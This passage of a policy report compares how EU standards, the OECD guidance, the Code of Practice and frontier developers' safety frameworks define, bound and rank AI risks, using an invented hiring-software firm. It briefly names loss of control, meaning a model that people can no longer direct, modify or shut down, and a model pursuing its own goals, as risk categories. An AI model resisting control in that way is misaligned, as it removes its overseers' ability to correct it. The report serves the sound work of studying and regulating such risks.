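The committee responsible for the European standards, run jointly by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, therefore chose to write its own risk management standard. The European Trade Union Confederation, which follows the committee's work, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) that the committee had declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. The original proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, was to compare ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 with the risk management requirements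 in Article 9 of the Act and fill the gaps.

#### What the draft standard counts as harm

The draft standard prEN 18228 is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to the text in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The draft defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights.

Interference does not require measurable loss. The draft's example is covert surveillance, which can interfere with a person's right to privacy even if the person never notices. By the same reasoning, the engineer is harmed if the ranking discriminates against her, even if she finds a better job the following week. Under the draft, people may also belong to a vulnerable group if they depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, which could describe many job applicants. The draft also covers foreseeable misuse, so Perlach would have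 to consider a recruiter who rejects everyone below tenth place without looking at their CVs.

An interference can count as a harm without being forbidden. The drafters distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which others may lawfully interfere with under certain conditions. An employer who reads an applicant's CV interferes with her privacy to some extent, but can have lawful grounds for doing so.

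The European draft's definition of risk comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. ISO and IEC already had this definition based on harm, but their AI risk guidance followed ISO 31000 instead. The draft adds interference with fundamental rights to Guide 51's definition of harm and removes damage to property and the environment, which now counts only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights. If Perlach's computing supplier polluted a river without endangering anyone, the OECD's definition would cover the pollution, but the draft's would not.

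People writing AI standards have had few precedents to follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, compared AI with more established sectors and warned that it is hard to write precise standards for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other non-physical harms. An engineer can measure the force at which a lift door stops closing, but there is no comparable measurement for a lost chance at a job interview.

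#### Where the standard stands

The draft entered the enquiry, the public comment stage, in May 2026. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments until 9 July, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards lists publication for 30 March 2027. That would leave about eight months before the duties for systems like Perlach's take effect in December 2027. The Commission would still have to publish the reference.

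To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If the committee uses this measure for prEN 18228, a harm that someone has pointed out is missing may not be added until the second edition.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the reference for EN 18286, a quality management standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. Perlach can use it to organise its procedures and records, but there is no harmonised standard yet for finding and judging risks.

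### Developers' tests for frontier models

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. The standards give a method for finding risks rather than a list of them. An organisation looks at sources of risk, possible events, the people affected and the limits of what it knows. The frameworks tend to start with a list of risks, typically chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can carry out AI research. Most of the frameworks do not define risk.

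OpenAI and Meta did publish tests for deciding whether a risk belongs in the framework. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a risk had to meet all five of these conditions:

- **Plausible:** the company can describe how a model would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** the company can test its models for the abilities involved.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
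- **Net new:** the harm could not happen in the same way without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could repair it.

Meta's 2025 test was similar. It required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, but not measurable.

A model that taught an untrained person to make a dangerous virus would meet both tests, if the person could not have learned how elsewhere. Convincing fraud emails written by a model probably would not, even though the total losses could be very large, because criminals wrote such emails before AI and banks can refund some victims.

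The "net new" condition depends on what the company compares its model with. Ziosi and colleagues note that OpenAI refers explicitly to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and that Microsoft seems to rely on the same idea. If five companies release equally dangerous models within a month of each other, and each includes the other four models in its baseline, each can conclude that its own model adds almost no risk, although the five together have added a great deal. Excluding all frontier models from the baseline would avoid this problem.

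### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a list of risks that they cannot shorten. Independent experts drafted it. Following it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The chapter on safety applies to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, and requires signatories always to assess four risks:

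- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model helps someone carry out an attack or cause an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

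The first and third of these closely match the developers' own lists. But an outside list can also commit a developer to assessing a risk that its own list leaves out. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework in April 2025, but agreed to assess harmful manipulation when it signed the Code that summer. Meta declined to sign the Code.

The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the procedure, which works roughly like this:

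1. The developer makes an inventory of potential risks. It uses general research, information about the particular model, incident reports, data from after release, and any guidance from the EU's AI Office, its Scientific Panel or, where officially endorsed, the international network of AI safety institutes.
2. It examines the characteristics and sources of each risk. These include what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people will have access to it.
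3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It writes detailed scenarios for each systemic risk, including the four on the list, and uses them in the analysis that follows.

The inventory has to cover public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. How quickly a harm happens and how hard it is to reverse also matter, but a risk can be systemic without being fast or hard to reverse. OpenAI's and Meta's tests, by contrast, exclude any harm that is both slow and repairable.

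A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and earlier if a serious incident or a change in the model suggests that the framework no longer works. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must also look for unexpected abilities through open-ended testing and give free access to their models to independent evaluators, who may find risks that the company's staff overlooked.

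### One harm under each test

Imagine that a frontier developer's chatbot has 50 million regular users. Many of them talk to it every evening and gradually stop seeing their friends. After two years, the chatbot has caused depression in one user in a thousand, or 50,000 people. But there was no single event that a newspaper could report, and no individual user could prove that the chatbot was responsible.

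OpenAI's 2025 test would probably exclude this harm. The harm is plausible, since psychologists could easily describe how it might happen. It is difficult to measure before release, because it takes months to develop and a model is tested for only hours or days. Whether it is severe depends on how many of the 50,000 cases count as grave injuries. The company could argue that it is not net new, because lonely people already spent their evenings on social media, although a chatbot that answers them personally is arguably different.

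The last condition is the hardest to meet because the harm is slow, many people recover from depression, and the company can change the chatbot once it notices the problem. Some individual harms, such as suicides, would be irremediable, but the company could still say it would have time to act before deaths reached the scale its framework requires. Meta's test has no measurability condition, but it would probably exclude the harm for the same reason.

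The harm is not among the Code's four listed risks either. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but it concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and here nobody set out to make users lonely. The developer could still identify the harm through the wider procedure, since the Code mentions public mental health as an example of what to consider, and complaints from users could alert the developer to the problem. The developer would then have to decide whether the harm is specific to the most advanced models. It might say that older and weaker chatbots have the same effect. An AI Office official might reply that people talk to the new one for longer because it is better at conversation.

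The EU's duty to manage harms from high-risk AI systems would not normally cover depression caused by a companion chatbot. Depression is damage to health, so it fits the draft standard's definition of harm, but the AI Act's list of high-risk uses is too narrow to include companion chatbots.

| Test | Would it admit the harm? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Possibly | Whether users' wellbeing, or the cost of harming it, affects the company's objectives |
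| OECD guidance | Yes | The company's product has an adverse impact on people |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Usually not | A companion chatbot is not a listed use |
| Code of Practice, listed risks | Probably not | Nobody is strategically manipulating users |
| Code of Practice, wider procedure | Possibly | Whether the harm is specific to the most advanced models |
| OpenAI's 2025 test | Probably not | The harm is slow and largely repairable |
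| Meta's 2025 test | Probably not | The harm is slow and largely repairable |

The harm fits the OECD's definition most easily, and would still fit if another company had built the companion app on the developer's model. But the OECD guidance is voluntary. Of the binding rules, only those for the most capable models seem likely to cover this harm, and only if the developer or the AI Office decides that it is systemic.

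### Slow and scattered harms

The example illustrates a common objection to letting developers write their own tests. A company can choose conditions that include rare disasters but exclude the everyday harms its product is more likely to cause. It also has a financial reason to do so, since reducing the time people spend with a popular chatbot would lower its revenue, while refusing to help with biological weapons costs it very little.

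Developers can reasonably reply that a frontier safety framework can stop a release, so it cannot sensibly cover every harm on a long list. If bad medical advice, loneliness and fraud could each stop a release, the company would either release nothing or start ignoring its own rules. The harms also differ in how easily they can be corrected, since a company can quickly update a chatbot that makes people lonely but nobody can recall a virus. Ziosi and colleagues themselves recommend that future standards include criteria for which risks to cover, such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy.

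This seems to me a good defence of a short list for one particular policy, but not of leaving the other harms unmanaged.

A company can only correct a harm that develops slowly after release if someone there is measuring it, and a framework that excludes the harm doesn't assign anyone to measure it. An ordinary product safety policy could assign that job, if it also names the harm, sets a point at which staff must act and gives them the authority to change a profitable feature.

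The measurability condition is harder to defend than the condition about speed, because a harm that a company cannot measure may still be large. Under ISO 31000, organisations should take account of the limits of their knowledge when they identify risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier safety frameworks tend not to mention such limits, even though the risks they cover are highly uncertain. A developer could keep an unmeasurable risk on its list, record that it has no good test yet, and fund research to develop one.

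### Harms that negotiated texts leave out

Governments and standards committees can leave harms out too. OECD Watch's main disappointment with the OECD's 2026 guidance is that it has no list of risks. The group wanted detailed examples of harm to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also criticises the OECD for not discussing governments as users of AI, including repressive regimes that might misuse it. A company selling face recognition to a police force would find little in the guidance about how the police might misuse it.

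Trade unions had a similar complaint. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD regretted the lack of concrete recommendations on specific risks, such as violations of labour rights along the AI supply chain. The committee also wanted the OECD to acknowledge the importance of collective bargaining and to say that AI deployment needs to comply with the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work.

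The OECD replies that a definitive list would soon be out of date. Petterson defends the guidance because it is the only government-backed framework to cover the whole AI value chain, and because it gives practical examples for each group of companies. Even OECD Watch considers the guidance useful, welcomes its emphasis on consulting affected people, and expects the OECD to publish online models that apply it to specific risks and users.

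The OECD's online examples could answer much of the criticism, because the OECD can add to them more easily than governments can renegotiate a text. Until the examples appear, Perlach's managers might not think to ask whether the people labelling CVs have to read hundreds an hour.

A detailed list has the opposite weakness, since people tend to stop looking when they reach the end of it. The Code of Practice reduces this danger by requiring a wider search, but the developer does the searching and makes the first decision about what it has found. The AI Office can question the developer's report, but omissions are harder to notice than weak arguments because a risk missing from the inventory may not appear in the report at all.

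A company using a self-set framework can at least act quickly. If Perlach learned that its software ranked people with foreign surnames lower, it could add the harm to its register that day without waiting for a committee. The EU's rules allow this, since a provider can always count more harms than the law requires, but the difficulty is with companies that would rather count fewer.

Another question is who negotiates the norms. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, points out that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have to make ["broader discretionary choices"](European Ombudsman) about how to protect fundamental rights.

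The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that these bodies work more openly. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a separate European effort to bring more stakeholders into the drafting. Their participation directly affects the content of the standards, because a trade unionist would probably think of the labellers, whom a committee made up mainly of software companies might overlook.

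## Setting how much risk is acceptable

Perlach's engineers can reduce how often the software marks down people who took time off to raise children, but they cannot promise that it will never happen. The managers have to decide whether the remaining errors are few enough to keep selling the product. Neither NIST nor the EU AI Act sets a numerical limit. NIST leaves the decision to the managers, and the Act also leaves them the first judgement but regulates how they reach it.

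### Why NIST sets no limit

According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its framework, the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the context and the particular use. Perlach's customer has to make a phone call after a wrong answer about an invoice, while a wrong answer about a drug dose could kill someone. A single limit on wrong answers would be far too strict for invoices or far too loose for drug doses. NIST also expects the acceptable level to change as AI systems, policies and social norms change.

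Limits on risk are also hard to set because there is no consensus on how to measure AI risk reliably, and laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. NIST adds that an organisation replacing human work needs a human baseline to compare the system with. For example, Perlach's software might overlook four good applicants in a hundred, which would be an improvement if recruiters reading the same CVs overlooked seven. But few employers have counted their recruiters' mistakes.

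NIST acknowledges that in some contexts nobody yet knows how to specify the "reasonable" risk tolerance it asks for, and that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable there. NIST tells organisations to stop in the gravest cases, but otherwise a company willing to tolerate a lot of harm could follow every step of the framework correctly.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". If Perlach found ten weaknesses, each small enough to accept, it would still have to consider whether all ten together were acceptable.

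The article does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management process and must complete it before selling the product. An authority may later disagree.

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Perlach might first retrain its software to ignore gaps in employment, then send CVs with long gaps to a human reader, and finally warn recruiters about the remaining errors. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so Perlach does not have to solve the general shortage of part-time engineering jobs.

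Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. The Act does not set a maximum error rate, so Perlach must write down its own before it sees the test results, which makes it harder to pick a limit just because the product meets it.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a commentary on the draft law, defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". By this definition, Perlach's managers would have to consider how much risk the public would accept from hiring software. That could be much less than their customers would accept, since employers rarely find out when the software rejects a good applicant.

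The draft European standard on risk management, published by iTeh Standards, also "does not specify acceptable risk levels", though it requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability. It has separate processes for setting the criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Perlach will be able to use the standard to set and document a limit, but not to find out which limit would satisfy an authority.

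### As far as possible or as far as is reasonable

The Commission's original draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable, especially if authorities read it narrowly. An engineer can nearly always run one more test or add one more safeguard, so a provider could hardly ever show that it had done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. They drew on negligence law and the EU's rules for medical devices to explain what "reasonable" would involve.

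The final law is somewhere in between. Legislators replaced "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible" and limited the search for risks to known and reasonably foreseeable ones. But they did not adopt Parliament's proposal to make reasonableness the explicit test for residual risk.

The difference could cost a provider a lot of money. Suppose Perlach has two possible fixes, one costing €20,000 that would prevent 300 wrongful rejections a year, and another costing €500,000 that would prevent 20 more.

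On a strict reading, Perlach has to adopt both because both are technically feasible and the article does not mention cost at that point. This reading protects applicants, who bear the harm while Perlach keeps any savings. It is also simpler for authorities to apply, since they need to check only whether a fix exists and works.

On a more lenient reading, Perlach has to adopt the first fix but perhaps not the second. Article 9 calls for "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing them, and one of the Act's aims is to support innovation. Negligence law often similarly requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If Perlach had to pay for every feasible improvement, it might withdraw a product that was already fairer than the recruiters it assisted.

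Under the lenient reading, Perlach must put a value on a lost interview. The second fix would cost €25,000 for each interview saved in its first year, and less if it worked for longer. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note that money is a better measure of harm to some rights, such as property, than to others, such as freedom of expression. Courts sometimes put a price on intangible harm, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But an award made after the event is a poor guide to what Perlach should spend on prevention. When no sensible price exists, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences with rights by seriousness, for example from low to very high.

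Lawyers also disagree about whether a system's usefulness can justify more risk. A cancer detector and a program that calculates staff bonuses might leave similar residual risks, but most people would probably accept more risk from the detector. Ebers (2024) criticises the AI Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Gasiola and colleagues reply, in effect, that legislators built this balance into the Act's categories. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical and safety purposes. This exception is good evidence that legislators weighed benefits when they wrote the list of bans, but weaker evidence that a provider may offset its own product's benefits against harm to other people.

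The duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so courts have not yet had to choose between the readings. Until a court decides, Perlach would be wise to adopt every cheap fix and record why it rejected any expensive one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in the judgements, and they want affected people to have a meaningful say. Even under a reasonableness test, Perlach's managers would be poorly placed to judge alone how much an interview matters to a mother returning to work.

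### From an estimate to a decision

Whatever limit an organisation chooses, it has to compare the limit with an estimate of the risk. The steps are roughly these:

1. Define the event whose probability it will estimate.
2. Estimate how probable the harm is and how severe it would be.
3. Combine the two into a level of risk.
4. Compare that level with the criteria it set beforehand.
5. Accept the risk, add safeguards, investigate further or stop.
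6. Estimate the residual risk after adding safeguards, and decide again.

The first step, defining the risk, can completely change the result. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. The risk per conversation is tiny, but if people have ten million conversations with it every day, it gives dangerous advice about ten times a day. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider could describe the same system as low-risk or high-risk by choosing whether to define the risk per conversation or per day.

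The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results, which gives the expected risk. This method can give a minor harm the same score as a much less likely catastrophe. For example, on an invented scale of severity, a harm of 10 with a probability of one in ten scores 1, and so does a harm of one million with a probability of one in a million.

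Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act puts severity first, because it bans some practices however improbable the harm is. On their reading, a provider would check how severe a harm could be and consider its probability only afterwards. The assessment would then depend much less on the probability estimate, which is often the weakest part of the calculation.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for evaluating risk before safeguards are added and again afterwards. The second evaluation is easy to skip, but a company needs it to know whether its safeguards were enough. Ziosi and colleagues found that Microsoft's framework included this second evaluation before deciding on release, but that it was less common among developers' frameworks.

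#### Two firms with the same estimate

Suppose Perlach and an invented rival, Aumeister Systems, each test their software on the same 2,000 CVs from qualified applicants. Each product wrongly drops eight people from the shortlist, an error rate of 0.4%. The companies agree on how bad it is for an applicant to lose an interview, so they have the same estimate of the risk.

Perlach set its limit for wrongly rejecting qualified applicants at 0.5%, and Aumeister set its limit at 0.2%. Perlach releases its product, while Aumeister holds its product back. If each product ranked 100,000 qualified applicants a year, Perlach would accept up to 500 wrongful rejections and Aumeister up to 200. NIST's framework allows both decisions if the companies can defend their limits as reasonable.

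Suppose a law caps the error rate at 0.3%. Perlach then has to hold its product back too. After some months of work, both companies reduce their error rates to 0.25%, and their decisions differ again.

| Error rate | Legal ceiling | Perlach (own limit 0.5%) | Aumeister (own limit 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | None | Releases | Holds back |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | Holds back | Holds back |
| 0.25% | 0.3% | Releases | Holds back |

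The ceiling overrides Perlach's more permissive limit and leaves Aumeister free to be stricter. It protects applicants from the worst products without requiring all companies to adopt the same limit. The AI Act sets no numerical ceiling for hiring software, so a European provider's position is closer to the first row of the table. The difference is that an authority could later reject the provider's judgement.

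A ceiling would also have to specify how companies measure the error rate, because the choice between a cautious and an optimistic estimate can matter as much as the limit itself. With only eight errors in 2,000 CVs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17% to 0.79%. If both companies used the top of that range, neither could release its product even without a legal ceiling, but both could if they used the bottom.

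An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose only 100 of the 2,000 applicants had taken a career break, and all eight errors were among them. The error rate would be 0.4% overall but 8% for those who had taken a break. A law that capped only the overall rate could allow a product that was very unfair to people who had taken career breaks, such as parents.

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for a provider's choice of whichever interpretation suits it. One way to do this is to collect very little data. If Perlach's true error rate were 0.4% and it tested only 50 CVs, it would have about an 82% chance of finding no errors, and a careless analyst could then report the risk as zero. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For Perlach, this could mean reporting the general rate, the rate for each group and the upper end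 of each interval, so that a reader could see whether the decision depended on a convenient choice.

### Tiers under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies more of this procedure, but still lets the developer set the levels. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks the Code lists. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, though the developer may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached. For systemic risks outside the list, the developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

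The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that approach. The approach must include a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and safeguards may work less well than expected. The developer may go ahead with developing or releasing the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Two developers might test whether their models can break into a simulated company network without help. One requires stronger safeguards when a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the other when it succeeds in 80%. Both thresholds are measurable and could meet the formal requirements. A model that succeeds half the time would trigger stronger safeguards for the first developer but not the second.

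The second developer would at least have to explain its choice in a document for the EU's AI Office. An official who had read the first developer's document could then ask why the two figures were so far apart. If the second developer had only its own framework to follow, it could have written "significant cyber capability" without defining it. The Code therefore makes differences between tolerances easier to see, though it does not remove them.

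### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Most frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds as their risk criteria. In the five frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared with international standards, these thresholds were mostly qualitative. They were typically descriptions of a catastrophic situation to avoid, with no indication of how probable it would have to be before the company acted.

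A capability is only one part of a risk. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus poses little risk on an isolated computer used by three vetted scientists, but much more if anybody can download it. To estimate the risk, a developer also has to consider who can use the model, what else they would need to cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often did not spell out how capabilities relate to the likelihood and consequences of harm.

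Risk thresholds are difficult to compare, even within one company. Anthropic numbered its safety levels and based them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. But a reader could not tell whether level 4 for biological weapons represented as much risk as level 4 for automated AI research. OpenAI instead used two levels, "high" and "critical", and Amazon used a single threshold for each type of risk.

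The figures that developers did publish covered different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) quotes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as setting its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. This is much lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's test for severe harm, but neither company stated what probability of such a disaster it would accept, so the figures don't show which would accept more risk. A 1% chance of 100 deaths, for example, carries the same expected number of deaths as a 0.1% chance of 1,000.

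OpenAI also had a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself. A model would reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Speed is fairly easy to measure, but OpenAI would still need to argue how much more dangerous the world becomes when AI research goes five times faster.

### Why aviation can use a number

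Ziosi and colleagues contrast these thresholds with aviation, where the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. A failure is catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

Nobody could confirm this limit just by watching one type of aircraft fly. If it flies a given number of hours without a catastrophic failure, the true rate of such failures is below about three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. Confirming the limit would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take more than 800 years to fly that many hours.

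Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failures of parts, which are common enough to measure. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any hour of flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. The calculation would not hold if a single fire could cut the pipes of all three systems.

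Chatbot conversations are poor evidence about the risk of catastrophic misuse, even though a popular chatbot can handle more of them in a week than an airline has flights in a decade. Somebody planning a biological attack might use the chatbot for a few hours and do the rest of the work elsewhere, so the developer could not tell from the log whether the plan succeeded. The absence of an attack so far may mean that the safeguards work, that nobody has seriously tried, or that an attempt is still under way.

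Developers would also struggle to calculate the rate from a system's parts. They can put several safeguards around a model, such as training it to refuse and using a second model to check its answers. But one clever prompt might defeat both, just as the fire cut all three pipes. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, and a developer may replace the model before collecting much evidence about it.

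Gasiola and colleagues describe how statisticians disagree about estimating the probability of events that have never happened. An analyst who relies only on observed frequencies gets zero. A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior judgement and gets a figure above zero, but with so little evidence the figure mostly reflects that judgement. A developer could publish "one in a million per year" for an AI-assisted pandemic on this basis, and the figure would look like aviation's limit despite having far less evidence behind it.

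This is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities of catastrophe, but numbers are still useful for what an organisation can measure. Perlach can measure wrongful rejections because they happen often and it can check them against the CVs. A frontier developer can measure how often expert testers get past its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues give a success rate below 1% as an example of a limit a company could set. They found that none of the twelve companies they studied had set a limit of this kind.

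### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

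The researchers scored each framework on every criterion, from 0% if it did not mention the matter to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent between companies.

| Company | Total score | Score for analysing and evaluating risk |
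|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

The criteria are deliberately demanding, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. However, a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes risk tolerance, it would score only 39%, the lowest of any area, because there was less good practice to copy.

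Meta scored highest for setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. Most companies described in words what they wanted to prevent. Meta, for example, listed specific catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. But no company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it chose its tolerance. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model might pursue its own goals, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

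Some limits also depended on what competitors did. Anthropic's framework allowed it to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little extra risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. Such a clause is understandable for a company that doubts its own restraint would prevent a disaster. But if every developer adopted one, a single careless company could lead all the others to loosen their limits.

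Few companies had made clear what would happen if they could not meet their own safety requirements. The highest score for commitments to halt development was 50%, which four companies received. One of them, xAI, said it "may" temporarily shut down a system, and only if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The scores are based on companies' documents, but a company may have stronger safeguards than it publishes or may fail to keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing the model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The researchers also had to judge, for example, whether a framework "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion. They published their quotations and reasons so that others could check them. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came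 third, and some of the researchers also wrote the earlier work that the criteria come from.

Other assessments ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. They attribute the difference to their narrow focus on written commitments, where Meta was more explicit. Their ranking is out of date for at least Anthropic, because they scored version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026.

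A company can also score well under this method for having a limit, even if the limit is a bad one. A developer that said it would accept a 10% chance per year of causing a thousand deaths could score well for stating both severity and probability, even though hardly anyone outside the company would agree to that risk.

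## Ranking the risks that are in scope

Perlach wants to reduce three risks but has only one small team of engineers. A faulty update could make the ranking software mark down disabled applicants, for example by penalising gaps in employment for medical treatment. The support chatbot could fail for several days, leaving customers without answers about their invoices. Somebody could break into the database and publish applicants' CVs. The managers' choice of where the engineers should start depends on whether they consider the cost to Perlach or the harm to other people.

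### Ranking by expected loss

Finance departments will be most familiar with multiplying the probability of an event by its cost to the organisation. The result, called the expected loss, is what the event would cost per year on average over a long period. ISO 31000 allows this method because it defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives.

Suppose Perlach's finance director estimates that an outage has a 50% chance of happening in a given year and would cost €150,000 in refunds. The expected loss is €75,000. A leak has a 5% chance and would cost €1 million in fines and lost customers, which gives €50,000. Unfair rejection of disabled applicants has a 10% chance and would cost €200,000 in legal claims and repairs, which gives €20,000. On these figures the engineers should start with the outage.

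The director can compare these amounts directly with the cost of prevention. For example, a backup system that prevented every outage would be worth up to €75,000 a year to Perlach.

Organisations without such precise estimates often use a likelihood and impact matrix. Staff score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiply the two scores, and colour the grid from green to red. An outage with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2 scores 8, while a leak with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 scores 5.

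The expected loss also depends on whether anybody notices the harm, so a harm ranks lower when its victims are less likely to discover it. If only one in five faulty updates came to light, Perlach's expected loss from unfair rejection would fall from €20,000 to €4,000, although just as many disabled applicants would lose interviews.

### Ranking by severity to people

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights rank risks by the harm to the people affected. Under Guiding Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its human rights impacts at once should begin with those that are most severe, or that a delay would make impossible to remedy. For example, if Perlach discovers on Monday that its software is wrongly rejecting people for a job that closes on Friday, it can still put them back on the shortlist, but by the following month the employer will have hired somebody else.

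That principle does not mention likelihood. The OECD does include it, and tells companies to rank adverse impacts by severity and likelihood together. It divides severity into three factors, so a company has four things to consider:

- **Scale** is the gravity of the harm. The OECD's examples include an AI system that determines the length of prison sentences.
- **Scope** is the reach of the harm, such as the number of people affected. A biased welfare system that cancels payments to thousands of families has a large scope.
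- **Irremediability** is how far it is impossible to restore people or the environment to their earlier situation. The example is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user.
- **Likelihood** is an estimate of whether the harm will occur. Evidence could include 20% of a chatbot's users reporting violent content.

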